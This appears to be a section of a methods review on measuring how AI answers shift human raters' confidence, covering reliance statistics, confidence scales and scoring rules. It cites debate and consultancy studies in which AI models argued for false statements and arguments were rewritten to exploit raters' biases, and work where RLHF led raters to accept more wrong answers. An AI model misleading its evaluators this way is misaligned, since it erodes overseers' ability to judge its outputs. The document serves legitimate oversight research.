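*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a change closer to pure leniency. Its 308 participants were given hard yes-or-no and two-option questions, each with a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. The response was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Participants then submitted their own answers, and whether they agreed with Theta works much like an accept-or-reject verdict. The last two columns give values calculated from the published percentages with the formulas above.

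| Theta's response | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations made participants agree more often with both right and wrong answers, mostly by making their criterion more lenient. Sources improved sensitivity and left the criterion nearly unchanged. The sensitivities in the first two rows are negative because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right. On these questions, the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones. Easier questions would change the levels, but the contrast between explanations and sources might well remain. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source,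 so the gain in sensitivity probably came from the minority who did.

People can also be too reluctant to accept AI answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When their own judgment disagreed with the AI's, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those pooled rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63. The verdicts of Wen and colleagues' raters imply a similarly low sensitivity but a negative criterion.

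Berger and colleagues describe these people as conservative advice-takers. Some of this conservatism must come from which cases they counted. A person who has already chosen the other answer starts with a credence below 0.5 in the AI's answer, and must raise it substantially to accept that answer, even with a threshold of 0.5. Raters who have not yet chosen an answer need a smaller increase. So a positive criterion here may reflect low prior credences more than strict thresholds.

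The same ambiguity affects the experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026). Its 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion for saying "present" was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that got a recommendation than among people working alone. The criterion of a group that could explore the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from that of people working alone. Knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but not the criterion.

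Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower the amount of evidence people demand, but the recommendations may instead have raised people's credence that the answer was "present". Participants working alone were very reluctant to say "present", with a criterion of about 1.16. If the AI system said it more often than they did, anyone who gave its advice some weight would also say it more often, without any change in their threshold. We can't tell from verdicts alone which explanation is right.

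A rater's readiness to accept can also vary from one answer to the next. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, review research on how people judge true and false information. Besides sensitivity and an overall threshold, they identify people's tendency to accept information that agrees with their existing views. On contested topics, a system could therefore raise its acceptance rate by telling raters what they already believe, even if they became no more lenient toward other answers.

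## Confidence ratings

Confidence ratings can show changes in a rater's credence that don't change the verdict. With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, for example, a rise from 0.30 to 0.45 changes the rating, but the rater still rejects the answer. Ratings show this reliably only if they are the rater's probability that the answer is correct, and many studies collect something else.

### What the question asks for

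The direct way to ask for a credence is "How likely is it that this answer is correct, from 0% to 100%?" The researcher can then read a response of 45% as a credence of 0.45 without any conversion.

Many studies instead have raters choose between two answers and say how likely their choice is to be right. Suppose a rater first chooses answer A with 60% confidence, then reads an AI system's argument and chooses answer B with 70% confidence. The stated confidence has risen by 10 points, but the rater's credence in A has fallen from 60% to 30%, because 70% for B leaves 30% for A. If A is correct, the rater has moved 30 points toward the wrong answer, and a researcher who compared only the stated confidences would miss this. If there are three or more options, 70% for B means only that the rater's credence in A is at most 30%.

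Other studies ask "How confident are you?" on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". No point on this scale has a defined probability. "Not at all" could mean that the answer is certainly wrong or that the rater is guessing. People can also take "confident" to mean how firmly they hold an estimate. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, respondents gave both a probability and a confidence rating for each of several short medical vignettes. For one vignette, the average probability was about 15 and the average confidence about 88, presumably because respondents felt sure that the probability was low. Reading that confidence rating as a probability would overstate their estimate by more than 70 points.

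Results can also depend on whether raters are asked about their confidence in the AI system's answer or in their own. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared four ways of presenting a language model's answers, which differed in how finely they showed the model's uncertainty. Participants rated their confidence in the model's response and in their own final answer, each on a five-point scale. Average confidence in the model's response was between 3.44 and 3.62 in all four conditions, with no significant differences, but participants' confidence in their own answers did differ between two of the conditions.

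### Confidence after debate and consultancy

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements and rate their confidence in the choice, before and after hearing from an AI system. The ratings ran from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). The statements were about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then concluded that supersonic travel was not viable.

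After giving their first choice and rating, some participants read a three-round debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements. Others took part in a consultancy, in which they could question a single copy that argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Each participant judged one pair of statements and was told not to look anything up.

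The last row of the table converts the average ratings in a way that the next part of this section explains.

| | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after | Debate, before | Debate, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters | 80 | 80 | 92 | 92 |
| Chose the true statement | 51.25% | 48.75% | 41.30% | 57.61% |
| Average confidence rating | 57.44 | 73.39 | 58.20 | 67.89 |
| Average rating if 0 means a coin flip | 78.7% | 86.7% | 79.1% | 83.9% |

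Accuracy improved significantly under debate but not under consultancy, yet confidence rose more under consultancy (16 points) than under debate (10 points). Carro and colleagues suggest that confidence gained without an opponent's scrutiny may be overconfidence.

The figures on changes of mind are more revealing than the final accuracies, which differ by 9 points with a margin of error of about 15. Among raters who began with the true statement, 18 of 41 abandoned it under consultancy, but only 4 of 38 did under debate. Raters who began with the false statement switched at similar rates, 16 of 39 under consultancy and 19 of 54 under debate. So the advantage of debate was mostly that a smaller share of raters abandoned a correct answer.

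The rise in confidence also seems to come from what raters read about the particular question. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered about a different pair of statements on the same topic. Their average rating rose by only 4 points, from 53.08 to 57.14, which was not statistically significant. If people gave higher ratings just because they were using the scale a second time, this group's ratings should have risen about as much as the others'.

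### Two readings of the same rise

The simplest way to turn these ratings into probabilities is to treat 57.44 as 57.44%. On this reading, the average probability that consultancy raters gave their own choice rose by about 16 points. But a rater who is "not at all confident" in a choice between two statements may mean that it was a guess. A rating of 0 would then stand for a probability of 0.5, a rating of 100 would stand for certainty, and a rating of c would convert to

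p = 0.5 + c/200

On this coin-flip reading, the average probability rose from 0.787 to 0.867, or about 8 points.

How overconfident the raters were at the start depends heavily on which reading is correct. If the ratings are percentages, the consultancy raters' average confidence was 6 points above their accuracy before the session and 25 points above it afterwards. On the coin-flip reading, the gap grew from 27 points to 38. Either way, consultancy made raters more overconfident, while debate narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

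Neither reading can be right for every rater. Before the debate, raters in the different-question group who held a false general belief about the topic gave ratings averaging 48.54, so some of them must have given ratings below 50. If those ratings were percentages, these raters would have picked the statement they thought less likely. The coin-flip reading avoids this problem, but it assumes that "extremely confident" means certain and that the steps between the ends of the scale are even, and the scale defines neither that way.

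Both calculations are only illustrations, because they use averages and ignore raters who changed sides, as 42.5% did under consultancy. A rater who went from the true statement with a rating of 60 to the false statement with a rating of 70 would count as 10 points more confident. But their credence in the true statement would have fallen from 0.6 to 0.3 if the ratings are percentages, or from 0.80 to 0.15 on the coin-flip reading. Compared with the percentage reading, the coin-flip reading therefore halves the measured shift in credence for raters who keep their choice but more than doubles it for this rater.

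A rise in average confidence also doesn't mean that raters shifted toward the false statement. About half the consultancy raters chose the true statement both before and after the session. If those who were right and those who were wrong were equally confident, the average credence in the true statement fell by only 1 or 2 points on either reading. Raters became surer in both directions, and the changes nearly canceled out. To measure how far the model misled people, a researcher would have to convert each rater's two reports separately and look only at the sessions in which the model argued for the false statement. Carro and colleagues have published their data, so others could try this.

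### Confidence and accuracy in detective debates

Confidence ratings sometimes help distinguish correct judgments from incorrect ones, at least to some degree. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgments of raters who had read debates on their own question, and 61.3% were correct. The share rose to 74.0% among judgments with a confidence rating of at least 75, and to 75.0% among those rated at least 85. These raters were still overconfident on either reading of the ratings. Confidence helped less when votes were combined. In 72 artificial groups of three raters, weighting votes by confidence produced a correct majority in 47 groups, compared with 45 when all votes counted equally.

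*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found no such relationship. Each of the 369 participants read one debate about a detective story they had not read. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Participants chose a side and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and a correct choice earned a $0.50 bonus. In most of the debates, one side's arguments had been rewritten to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for example by adding length, jargon or fallacies. These changes moved choices toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

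The 107 participants who rated their confidence 6 or 7 were right less than half the time, compared with about 52% for all participants. In the rewritten debates, each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of having chosen the rewritten side, which would raise a 58% chance to about 62%. The evidence for this association is weak (p = 0.048). Participants gave only one rating, after the debate, so it is unclear whether the rewriting increased their confidence or whether people who are easily sure of things were also easier to persuade.

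The choice of stories probably matters a great deal. For each story, Liu and colleagues chose as the innocent suspect the one readers had most often thought guilty, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across stories. When a case is built around a tempting wrong answer, people who find the evidence clear will often be wrong. The same could happen with AI systems whose training has removed the visible flaws from their wrong answers. So researchers can't assume that confidence ratings that tracked accuracy on one set of questions will do so on another.

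### Rounding

Even raters who understand that they should give a probability use the scale in their own ways. Economists have studied these habits in large surveys that ask for the "percent chance" of future events. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) analyzed seven rounds of the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, from 2002 to 2014. Respondents gave the chance of events such as living to 75, losing their job or leaving an inheritance. Nearly all the answers were multiples of 5 or 10. Numbers between 26 and 74 that were not multiples of 5 made up at most about 0.2% of the answers to any question.

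About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle. For example, a person might say 2% or 97%, but never 52%. Only about 5% of respondents did the reverse. Respondents also used 25% and 75% more often than other multiples of 5 in the middle of the scale, such as 35% or 65%.

Rounding is partly a personal habit. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted respondents into seven categories, from those who answered nothing to those who used fine gradations in the middle of the scale. In 2014, 78% were in the same category as in 2002 or a neighboring one. But the two largest categories are neighbors, and given the published category sizes, about 69% would have matched by chance, so this stability is less remarkable than the researchers claim. The share in exactly the same category was 39%, compared with 29% expected by chance. A rater's past rounding is therefore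 a useful but not very reliable guide to later rounding.

Their remedy is to treat each answer as a range. Someone who answers 5, 85, 30 and 60 to four questions about personal finances seems to round to the nearest 5 near the ends of the scale and to the nearest 10 in the middle, so the 60 stands for a range from 55 to 65. If a person uses only 0, 50 and 100, an answer of 50 could mean anything from 25 to 75. The method requires many answers from each person, and the average respondent in the survey gave 107. Raters who judge AI answers for a living would easily give enough, but the people in the debate experiments gave only one or two ratings each.

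### Fifty as "no idea"

Survey respondents also answer "50%" more often than seems reasonable. In the Health and Retirement Study, between 2% and 34% of answers were "50%", depending on the question. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. People were more likely to say they did not know after answering "50%" than after other answers, especially if they had less education or less skill with numbers. The answers explained as "don't know" were also less closely related to people's age and illnesses, which suggests that they contained less information about actual risk.

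A rater who can't check an AI system's answer may still have a credence of 70% that it is correct, because they believe the system is usually right. If they write 50 to mean "I can't tell" and then 80 after reading the explanation, the researcher records a rise of 30 points when their credence rose by only 10. Using 50% to express ignorance is more sensible when a rater is choosing between two equally plausible answers.

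Changing the response format can reduce the problem. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reports an online survey of the Dutch public that randomly assigned people either to type a percentage or to mark a point on a line from 0% to 100%. Those who used the line answered 0%, 50% or 100% less often, especially if they had little skill with numbers. Where the formats differed in predicting health behavior and outcomes, the line seemed slightly better. Researchers could also ask raters who answer 50% whether they mean it as an estimate or as "don't know", as in the 2012 survey.

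### The ends of the scale

How often people answer 0 or 100 varies even more than how often they answer 50. In the Health and Retirement Study, 0 and 100 made up about 8% of responses to a question about whether mutual funds would beat inflation by a wide margin, and 76% of responses to a question about leaving any inheritance. Much of this gap must reflect real differences in certainty, because people often know whether they have anything to leave.

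Raters' probabilities may also depend on the kind of uncertainty they face. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* argues that people give more extreme probabilities about facts that someone could know than about chance events, even when the evidence is equally strong. Whether a math solution is correct is a knowable fact, so we should expect raters of AI answers to use the ends of the scale more than they would when forecasting a coin toss or a stock price.

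Some raters avoid the ends of the scale, as Wen and colleagues' raters seem to have done when they hesitated to give programs 100%. A rater who never goes above 75% may hold the same credence as one who readily says 100%.

A scale with few labels can also push answers to the top. In the healthcare survey described in *Designing questionnaires*, 80% of respondents to a question about nurses chose the best of three labels, but only 48% chose the top score on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference was much smaller on another question, where 73% chose the best of four labels and 67% chose the top score. These were ratings of satisfaction, but a rater with a credence of 0.8 who must choose between "wrong", "unsure" and "correct" faces the same problem.

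### Labels and number of points

The number of points seems to matter less when a researcher wants only to separate right judgments from wrong ones. Tekin and Roediger (2017), in *The range of confidence scales*, had 96 students study lists of words and then judge whether they had seen each word in a larger set. The students rated their confidence on a scale of 4, 5, 20 or 100 points. When Tekin and Roediger grouped the longer scales into matching ranges, for example counting 76–100 as 4 out of 4, accuracy at each level of confidence was about the same across scales. An experiment with faces gave the same result. In earlier research they review, people given a 99-point scale often answered in steps of 5, effectively using a 20-point scale.

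Their results are also relevant to the two readings of the debate ratings, because these scales too ran from "not confident at all" to "totally confident". When students said they had seen a word before, they were right 46% of the time if their rating was in the bottom half of the scale. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, which fits the idea that low ratings mean a coin flip. But they were right only 61% of the time if their rating was in the third quarter, which is closer to the percentage reading (51% to 75%) than to the coin-flip reading (about 75% to 88%). Perhaps no single formula works for the whole scale. Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to what the students meant, since an overconfident student could mean 80% and be right 61% of the time.

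In *The relationship between confidence and accuracy*, adding numbers to verbal confidence labels did not change how accurate people were at each level of confidence. Respondents in *Medicine in words and numbers* gave similar probabilities whether their scale had words, numbers or both. Words alone work less well when someone else has to interpret them. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how closely 1,202 people's readings of probabilities agreed with an official scheme that gives each phrase a numerical range. Agreement was better with numbers, alone or next to the words, than with words alone, and people separated low probabilities from high ones more clearly. A researcher who needs a credence and not just a ranking should therefore put numbers on the scale and define its endpoints.

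It is less clear whether the scale should be one-sided, from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", or two-sided, from "certainly wrong" to "certainly right". *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a review of 88 publications, found the evidence too mixed to say which type gives better data. The midpoint of a two-sided scale has an obvious meaning, which is an advantage when measuring a shift.

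### Anchoring on the first report

Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgments too close to the first information one receives. It may cause a rater's second report to move too little from the first, which would make the measured shift too small.

The detective debates give only indirect evidence of this. Liu and colleagues tested a form of anchoring in which one side organized its later arguments around facts from the opening. This tactic moved choices toward that side by an estimated 9.2 points, but the 95% interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4. Speaking order had a much clearer effect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Both results concern other people's arguments, and a rater's own earlier number could have a stronger or weaker influence.

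In the consultancy sessions of Carro and colleagues, more than four in ten raters reversed a choice they had made shortly before, so any desire to be consistent did not stop them. But some of the others may have kept their first choice partly to be consistent. A researcher could estimate this effect by having a random half of the raters skip the first report and then comparing the two halves' final ratings.

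### Reports of 0 and 100

Reports at the ends of the scale cause a problem for any measure based on logarithms. A report of 100% for a wrong answer has infinite log odds because it gives the actual state a probability of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The shift from any earlier report below 100% is then also infinite, and one such rater among a thousand makes the average shift infinite. If the rater reports 100% both times, the shift is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

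How often this happens depends on the conversion. On the coin-flip reading, a confidence rating of 0 becomes 0.5 and produces no infinity, but on the percentage reading it becomes a probability of 0. On a five-level scale from 0% to 100%, like the one Wen and colleagues used, the lowest and highest levels produce infinities.

The usual solution is truncation, in which the researcher chooses limits, such as 1% and 99%, and replaces any report outside them with the nearer limit. The result is finite but depends on the limits. For example, suppose all raters begin at 50% on a wrong answer. After reading explanation X, every rater reports 85%. After reading explanation Y, nine in ten report 80% and one in ten reports 100%.

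| Upper limit | Log-odds shift of a rater who goes from 50% to 100% | Average shift with X | Average shift with Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.73 | 1.54 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.73 | 1.71 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.73 | 1.94 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 1.73 | 2.17 |

X is the more misleading explanation when the limit is 95% or 99%, but Y is when the limit is 99.9%, even though the raters' reports are the same. Measured in percentage points, X is more misleading whatever the limit, at 35 points compared with 32 for Y. A low limit also erases real differences. For example, a rater who moves from 96% to 99% shows no change when the limit is 95%.

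Rounding habits help somewhat in choosing a limit. If a rater uses multiples of 5 near the ends of the scale, a report of 100% means a credence of at least 97.5%, or log odds of at least 3.66. But the log odds have no upper bound, because the rater could be 98% sure or 99.9999% sure, and these credences are far apart on a logarithmic measure.

Log odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers can instead measure shifts in percentage points or with the Brier rule, which remain finite there. They can also report the median shift in log odds, which a few extreme reports hardly affect. If they need an average in log odds, they should choose the truncation limit before seeing the data and show the results for several limits. Removing 0% and 100% from the scale does not solve the problem, because raters who are certain will report 99% instead, which has the same effect as truncating at 99%.

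## Scoring payments and bets

A rater who earns a flat fee loses no money by giving a careless or exaggerated confidence rating, so economists often tie part of the payment to both the rating and whether the answer is correct. The most obvious formula pays $1 times the probability the rater gave to the true state ("correct" or "incorrect"), but this encourages exaggeration. If a rater's credence in "correct" is 0.8 and they report 80%, they can expect 0.8 × $0.80 + 0.2 × $0.20, or $0.68. If they report 100%, they can expect $0.80. Anyone with a credence above 0.5 maximizes their expected payment by reporting 100%.

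### Rules that reward honest reports

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives raters their highest expected score when they report their true credence. The best-known examples are the logarithmic rule and the quadratic rule, which is a version of the Brier rule. Let p be the rater's credence that the answer is correct, and q the probability they report.

Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the rater gave to the actual state. The rater's expected score is

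p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

As q increases, this changes at the rate p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p. The expected score therefore peaks at q = p. Changing the base of the logarithm only rescales the scores. In base 2, a rater with a credence of 0.8 faces these scores:

| Report | Score if correct | Score if incorrect | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
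| 50% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.76 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.92 |
| 100% | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

A rater who thinks an answer is 80% likely to be correct gains 0.25 by reporting 95% instead of 80% if the answer is correct, but loses 2 if it is incorrect.

Under the quadratic rule, a rater who reports probability q that an answer is correct scores 1 − (1 − q)² if it is correct and 1 − q² if it is incorrect. If the rater's actual credence is p, the expected score changes with q at the rate 2(p − q), so it peaks at q = p. Reporting q instead of p lowers the expected score by (q − p)². For example, a rater with a credence of 0.8 expects 0.84 from reporting 0.8 and 0.8175 from reporting 0.95.

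Quadratic scores always lie between 0 and 1, so a researcher can easily convert them to money. Logarithmic scores have no lower limit, so a rater who reported 100% for a wrong answer would owe an infinite amount. But the quadratic rule does little to discourage small errors in reporting. If a rater's credence is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the expected score by only 0.01, or one cent if the maximum payment is $1.

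### Scores for debate judges

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the logarithmic rule in an early comparison of debate and consultancy. Judges had to decide which of two answers to a question about a science fiction story was correct, but could not read the story. The debaters and consultants had read it and could reveal short quotations, and consultants argued for the correct answer half the time. In other sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. The 19 participants, mostly university debaters, served as both judges and debaters.

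The judge gave prior credences after reading the question, updated them every round, and chose when to stop. The score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. The length penalty doesn't depend on the reported probability, so an honest final report still maximizes the expected score. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored. Their incentive was a leaderboard that ranked them by average score.

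A leaderboard avoids infinite debts, but it may not reward honesty perfectly. A judge who has judged few debates and cares only about finishing first might do better with extreme reports, which will either put them on top or ruin their average. Michael and colleagues made this strategy less attractive by asking participants to maximize their average over many debates.

Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a person. Their final credences were also better calibrated in debates. Michael and colleagues sorted the credences into bins 10 points wide and averaged the gap between stated confidence and accuracy across the bins. This average, called the expected calibration error, was 0.11 for human debate and 0.17 for human consultancy. Judges in all settings were overconfident when they reported 90% or more. In human debates, those who reported at least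 95% were right 88% of the time.

The scores also show how much confident mistakes lower a judge's average. Judges in human consultancies averaged −1.24, below the −1 they would have scored by reporting 50% at the start and stopping. Most of the difference came from the length penalty, but even without it they would have scored only about −1, despite being right 74% of the time. Before the penalty, a judge with 74% accuracy averages −0.83 by always reporting 74%, but −1.18 by always reporting 95%.

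Only the final credence counted toward the score, so a judge could have reported any prior without losing points. This is a weakness in the design for measuring shifts in credence. Debaters could also see the judge's current credences, so a judge might have understated their confidence to draw out better arguments. The priors were probably not a serious problem here, because the stories were fictional and the judges had no way to guess the answers. In 91% of debates, they gave priors between 45% and 55%. Researchers who use questions on which raters already have opinions would need to score the prior as well.

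### Payments that reward exaggeration

Wen and colleagues, whose raters accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, paid for confidence in a different way. Their programming raters earned $9 for a right verdict with 100% confidence, $4 for a right verdict with 75%, $2 for "unsure", $2 for a wrong verdict with 75%, and $1 for a wrong verdict with 100%. If p is now the rater's credence that their own verdict is right, they can expect

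- 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars from reporting 100%,
- 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p dollars from reporting 75%,
- 2 dollars from reporting 50%.

The first option beats the second whenever p is above 1/6, and beats the third whenever p is above 1/8. A rater can always pick the likelier verdict, so p is never below 0.5. A rater who wants to maximize expected earnings should therefore always report 100%. Even a pure guess would earn an expected $5 when reported at 100%, compared with $3 when reported at 75%.

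Many raters nevertheless chose 75%. Caution about money probably doesn't explain this. Even a rater who valued payments logarithmically, so that going from $1 to $2 was worth as much as going from $4 to $8, would do best to report 100% for every p above 0.5. More cautious raters might choose 75%, but it seems likelier that many answered the question about their confidence and didn't work out how to maximize their pay. If so, their reports are more informative than we would expect from the payments, but we can't tell which raters were answering honestly and which were trying to earn the $9. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the payments are not a proper scoring rule.

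A proper rule with the same five levels and the same range of payments is easy to construct from the quadratic rule.

| Report | Wen and colleagues' payment | Quadratic payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100%, right | $9 | $9.00 |
| 75%, right | $4 | $8.50 |
| 50% | $2 | $7.00 |
| 75%, wrong | $2 | $4.50 |
| 100%, wrong | $1 | $1.00 |

With the quadratic payments, a rater does best to report the level nearest to their credence p, which is 50% if p is below 0.625, 75% if it is between 0.625 and 0.875, and 100% if it is higher.

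The quadratic payments, however, reward work less. A rater who doesn't look at the program can collect $7 by choosing "unsure", and finding out for certain whether the program works adds only $2. Under the original payments, finding out raises expected pay from $5 to $9. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from choosing 50%, and their payments do this well, but they also discourage honest confidence reports. A researcher could achieve both aims by using the quadratic payments with a wider range, but this would be more expensive.

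For question answering, raters earned $3 for a correct evaluation and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so their confidence in a verdict did not affect their pay.

### Risk aversion

Under a proper scoring rule, raters maximize their expected score by reporting their true credence, but if the score is paid in money, they may not want to maximize the expected payment. A risk-averse person values each extra dollar less than the one before, and will give up some expected money to make the payment more certain. Under the quadratic rule, a rater can do this by reporting a probability closer to 50% than their true credence. A report of exactly 50% earns 0.75 whether the answer is correct or not.

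To see how large the effect can be, let u(x) be the value the rater places on a payment x, and u′(x) the value of a little more money at that point. The best report then satisfies

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(payment if correct) / u′(payment if incorrect)]

A rater who reports more than 50% earns more when the answer is correct. A risk-averse rater values extra money less in that case, so they report lower odds than they believe. A report for a credence below 50% also moves toward 50%, for the same reason. If utility is the square root of the payment, a rater with a credence of 80% does best to report about 74%. The same rater reports a credence of 50% accurately, so a shift from 50% to 80% would look like 24 points instead of 30.

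A rater who is paid separately for a right verdict and for an accurate credence can also hedge between the two payments. If they accept an answer, they lose the first payment when it is wrong, and they can insure themselves against that loss by reporting a lower credence than they have. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) cites experiments in which some people hedged like this when they earned money both for a choice in a game and for a stated belief. The usual remedy is to pay for only one of the two, chosen at random afterwards.

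### The binarized scoring rule

Two common methods in economics are meant to work for risk-averse people. Both pay in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of amounts of money. Because the only outcomes are the prize or nothing, a cautious person has no safer middle amount to aim for, and everyone should want the highest chance of winning.

The binarized scoring rule uses the quadratic score as the chance of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, offered an $8 prize on these terms:

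| Report | Chance of winning if the event happened | Chance if it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |

A person with a credence of 0.8 who reports 80% has an overall chance of 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36%, or 84%. Reporting 70% gives 83%, and reporting 60% gives 80%.

Researchers can run this procedure without showing anyone a formula. After the rater gives a report, a computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. If the answer is correct, the rater loses only if both numbers are above the report. This happens with probability (1 − q)², so the chance of winning is 1 − (1 − q)², as the rule requires. If the answer is incorrect, the rater loses only if both numbers are at or below the report, which happens with probability q².

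The method still assumes that the prize is worth the same to the rater whether or not the answer is correct, which *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) calls state-independence. The quadratic rule with money requires both this and risk neutrality. The method also assumes that people can combine two layers of chance, first whether the answer is correct and then whether they win the draw, into a single probability. Economists disagree about how well people do this.

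### Bets at random odds

The other method is a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, or BDM, which researchers first used to measure the price people would accept for something. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, describe it for probabilities. The rater reports a number B from 0 to 100, and the computer then draws a whole number W from the same range. When B is at least W, the rater wins a prize if the statement is true. Otherwise, the rater gets a lottery with a W% chance of the same prize.

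Suppose a rater with a credence of 0.8 reports 60. If W is 70, they get a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, although they would prefer to bet on the answer, which they think is 80% likely to be correct. If they report 95 and W is 90, they get the bet on the answer, although they would prefer the 90% lottery. Only a report of 80 always gives them the option they prefer.

The mechanism amounts to an accept-or-reject choice at random odds, with W as the acceptance threshold. The researcher sets this threshold and so knows it, unlike the threshold behind an ordinary verdict. Healy's lecture notes, *ExpEcon Methods*, list several ways to present the same method, including an auction and a price list, in which the rater chooses between the bet and the lottery at each of many values of W. According to Burdea and Woon, two earlier studies found no significant difference between lists and direct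 reports.

In a simpler version, raters don't report a probability. The researcher draws W for each rater and then asks, "Would you rather win $1 if this answer is correct, or have a W% chance of winning $1?" If W is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, a rater with a credence of 0.8 will choose the bet on the answer 80% of the time. The share of a large group that chooses the bet on the answer therefore estimates the group's average credence.

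Suppose 400 raters see only a wrong answer, and 200 of them choose to bet on it. Another 400 see the answer with its explanation, and 320 choose the bet. The explanation has raised the average credence from about 0.5 to about 0.8, with a margin of error of about 6 points. This method measures the average shift in percentage points from one click per rater, without rounding to 50% or dispute about what "confident" means. It can't show which raters shifted or give an average in log odds, and it needs many more raters than direct reports.

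A dishonest report costs the rater even less under BDM than under the binarized scoring rule. A report 10 points away from the rater's actual credence lowers the chance of winning by 1 percentage point under the binarized rule and by half a point under BDM. With a prize of 40 cents, the expected losses are 0.4 and 0.2 cents.

### How people respond to these incentives

To test whether a method produces honest reports, a researcher needs to know what an honest report would be. Danz and colleagues therefore used induced probabilities, which are chances that the experimenter tells participants. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants learned the chance that it was red, for example 8 in 10. They reported how likely the urn was to be red, then saw two balls drawn from it, one at a time, and updated their report after each.

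Each participant did this ten times with the binarized scoring rule. About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. Everyone learned that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, but the versions differed in what else participants learned about the incentives. Danz and colleagues counted a first report as false if it differed at all from the stated chance. The last column shows the share of reports that erred toward 50% when the stated chance was not 50%.

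| Information about the incentives | False reports, all chances | False reports, chances other than 50% | Moved toward 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only that honesty is best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Also a description of the draw in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Exact chances of winning, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |

People who could see exactly how the method rewarded honesty were about twice as likely to report falsely as people who were told only that it did. In another version of the experiment, participants started with only that general statement and saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

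The table of chances shows why people are tempted to report a less extreme credence than they hold. Someone who believes 80% but reports 70% lowers their chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the event happened and raises it by 15 if it did not, for an overall loss of only 1 point. Several participants wrote afterwards that reporting 50% guaranteed them a 75% chance of winning. The calculator, which showed the overall chance of winning for any report, eliminated some false reports but not all. So some people probably misunderstood the combined lottery, while others seem to have wanted a decent chance of winning in either case.

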